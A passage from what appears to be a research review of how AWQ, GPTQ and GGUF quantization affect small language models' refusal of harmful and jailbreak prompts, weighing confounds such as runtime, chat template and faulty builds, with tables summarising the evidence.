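The changes in text quality also suggest a cause that AWQ and GPTQ have in common. For Llama-3.2-1B, ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a reply follows a reference answer, rose by 25.8 points with AWQ and 27.3 with GPTQ, while coherence rose by 17.9 and 18.3. Rounding would not normally improve a model that much, and two different methods would be unlikely to improve it by nearly the same amount. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, BERTScore fell by 13.7 points with one method and 13.0 with the other. A change of software or template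 would explain why each pair of figures is so close. However, an earlier Banterhearts test of two runtimes found no significant difference on any of seven quality measures. The AWQ and GPTQ builds also had the same bit width and group size, which could also explain the similar figures.

Software can't explain the whole drop in refusals. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate was 23 percentage points lower with GPTQ than with AWQ, although both builds ran in Transformers. The 95 percent intervals around the two rates don't overlap, so the quantization method affected the refusal rate.

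### What happens when the software stays the same

Kaya avoided the template problem by sending llama.cpp each prompt as a list of token numbers, already in the right template, so both programs in that study received the same input. Their results for the 16-bit models differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start and by 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts, and neither difference was significant. Kaya also fixed the date in Llama's template so that runs on different days would be comparable.

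In Kaya's study, which held the software constant, AWQ barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts, and GPTQ lowered it. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal rates of AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model each fell by more than 20 points. The two studies used different prompts and quantization programs, and Kaya's groups of 64 weights should cause less rounding error than Kadadekar's groups of 128. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that software caused the larger losses, but it makes it hard to argue that AWQ and GPTQ weaken refusal in general.

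*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also found only small changes. On the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the share of safe replies changed as follows:

| Model | Full precision | Change with AWQ | Change with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| A third model | 87.1% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | −2.6 | −4.6 |

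In both formats, the lower a model's baseline refusal rate, the more it lost, which fits the hypothesis. This is weak support, because three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Llama's full-precision result also had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, more than its loss with AWQ and not much less than its loss with GPTQ.

Faults in the quantization program can also cause large losses. Keeping some layers at 6 bits did not fix Kaya's failed GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, and Kaya concluded that the fault was in the GPTQ procedure on that model. The same procedure produced a working build of Llama-3.2-3B. An audit that included the failed build would record a very large loss unrelated to how firmly the original model refused.

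A change of software could make the hypothesis look either stronger or weaker. If some models refuse often in Ollama only because of its template, they will have high baselines and then lose many refusals in Transformers, which would count against the hypothesis even if rounding did no damage. Kadadekar's GPTQ figures are among the strongest evidence against claim (b), so this possibility seriously weakens the case against that claim. The GGUF comparisons avoid this problem because they use Ollama on both sides, but the keyword detector and the judge give conflicting results for most of their large losses.

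### Newer models, and models trained for 4 bits

Most of the evidence on weight quantization comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Kadadekar warns against applying the findings to models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, or to the most capable systems. Ferrara tested two larger and more recent models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, but their refusal rates are too similar to show whether the baseline rate mattered.

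Some developers now use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding at each training step so that the weights settle where rounding does little harm. Kaya did not test such models. Including them in a comparison across models could create a misleading link between refusal rate and robustness to quantization, because a developer with the resources for this extra training may also train refusal more thoroughly. The model would then refuse often and keep refusing after quantization, but it would keep refusing because of the quantization-aware training.

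The hypothesis is also less useful for models whose developer releases the 4-bit version as the main product, because the developer can run safety tests on that version directly instead of predicting its refusal rate from a 16-bit copy. Prediction becomes useful again when someone else converts the release to another format.

The table shows which way each rival explanation would probably bias a comparison across models, and which studies remove at least part of that bias.

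| Rival explanation | Expected bias | Studies that control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Towards the hypothesis, if larger models refuse more and tolerate rounding better | Kadadekar, within two families; Kaya and Liu and colleagues, within single models |
| Family | Either way; related models also make a chance pattern look firmer than it is | Kaya and Liu and colleagues, within single models |
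| Pretraining length | Against the hypothesis, if longer training brings both more refusal and more fragility | Kaya and Liu and colleagues, within single models |
| Training method | Either way | Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, but without quantization |
| Quantization method and faulty builds | Mostly random, but one failed build can decide the result of a small study | Kaya, with several methods at equal bits per weight |
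| Runtime and chat template | Against the hypothesis, if the template raises some baselines | Kaya, with identical input; Kadadekar, for GGUF builds only |
| Training for 4 bits | Towards the hypothesis, if the same developers also train refusal more thoroughly | None of the studies in this table |
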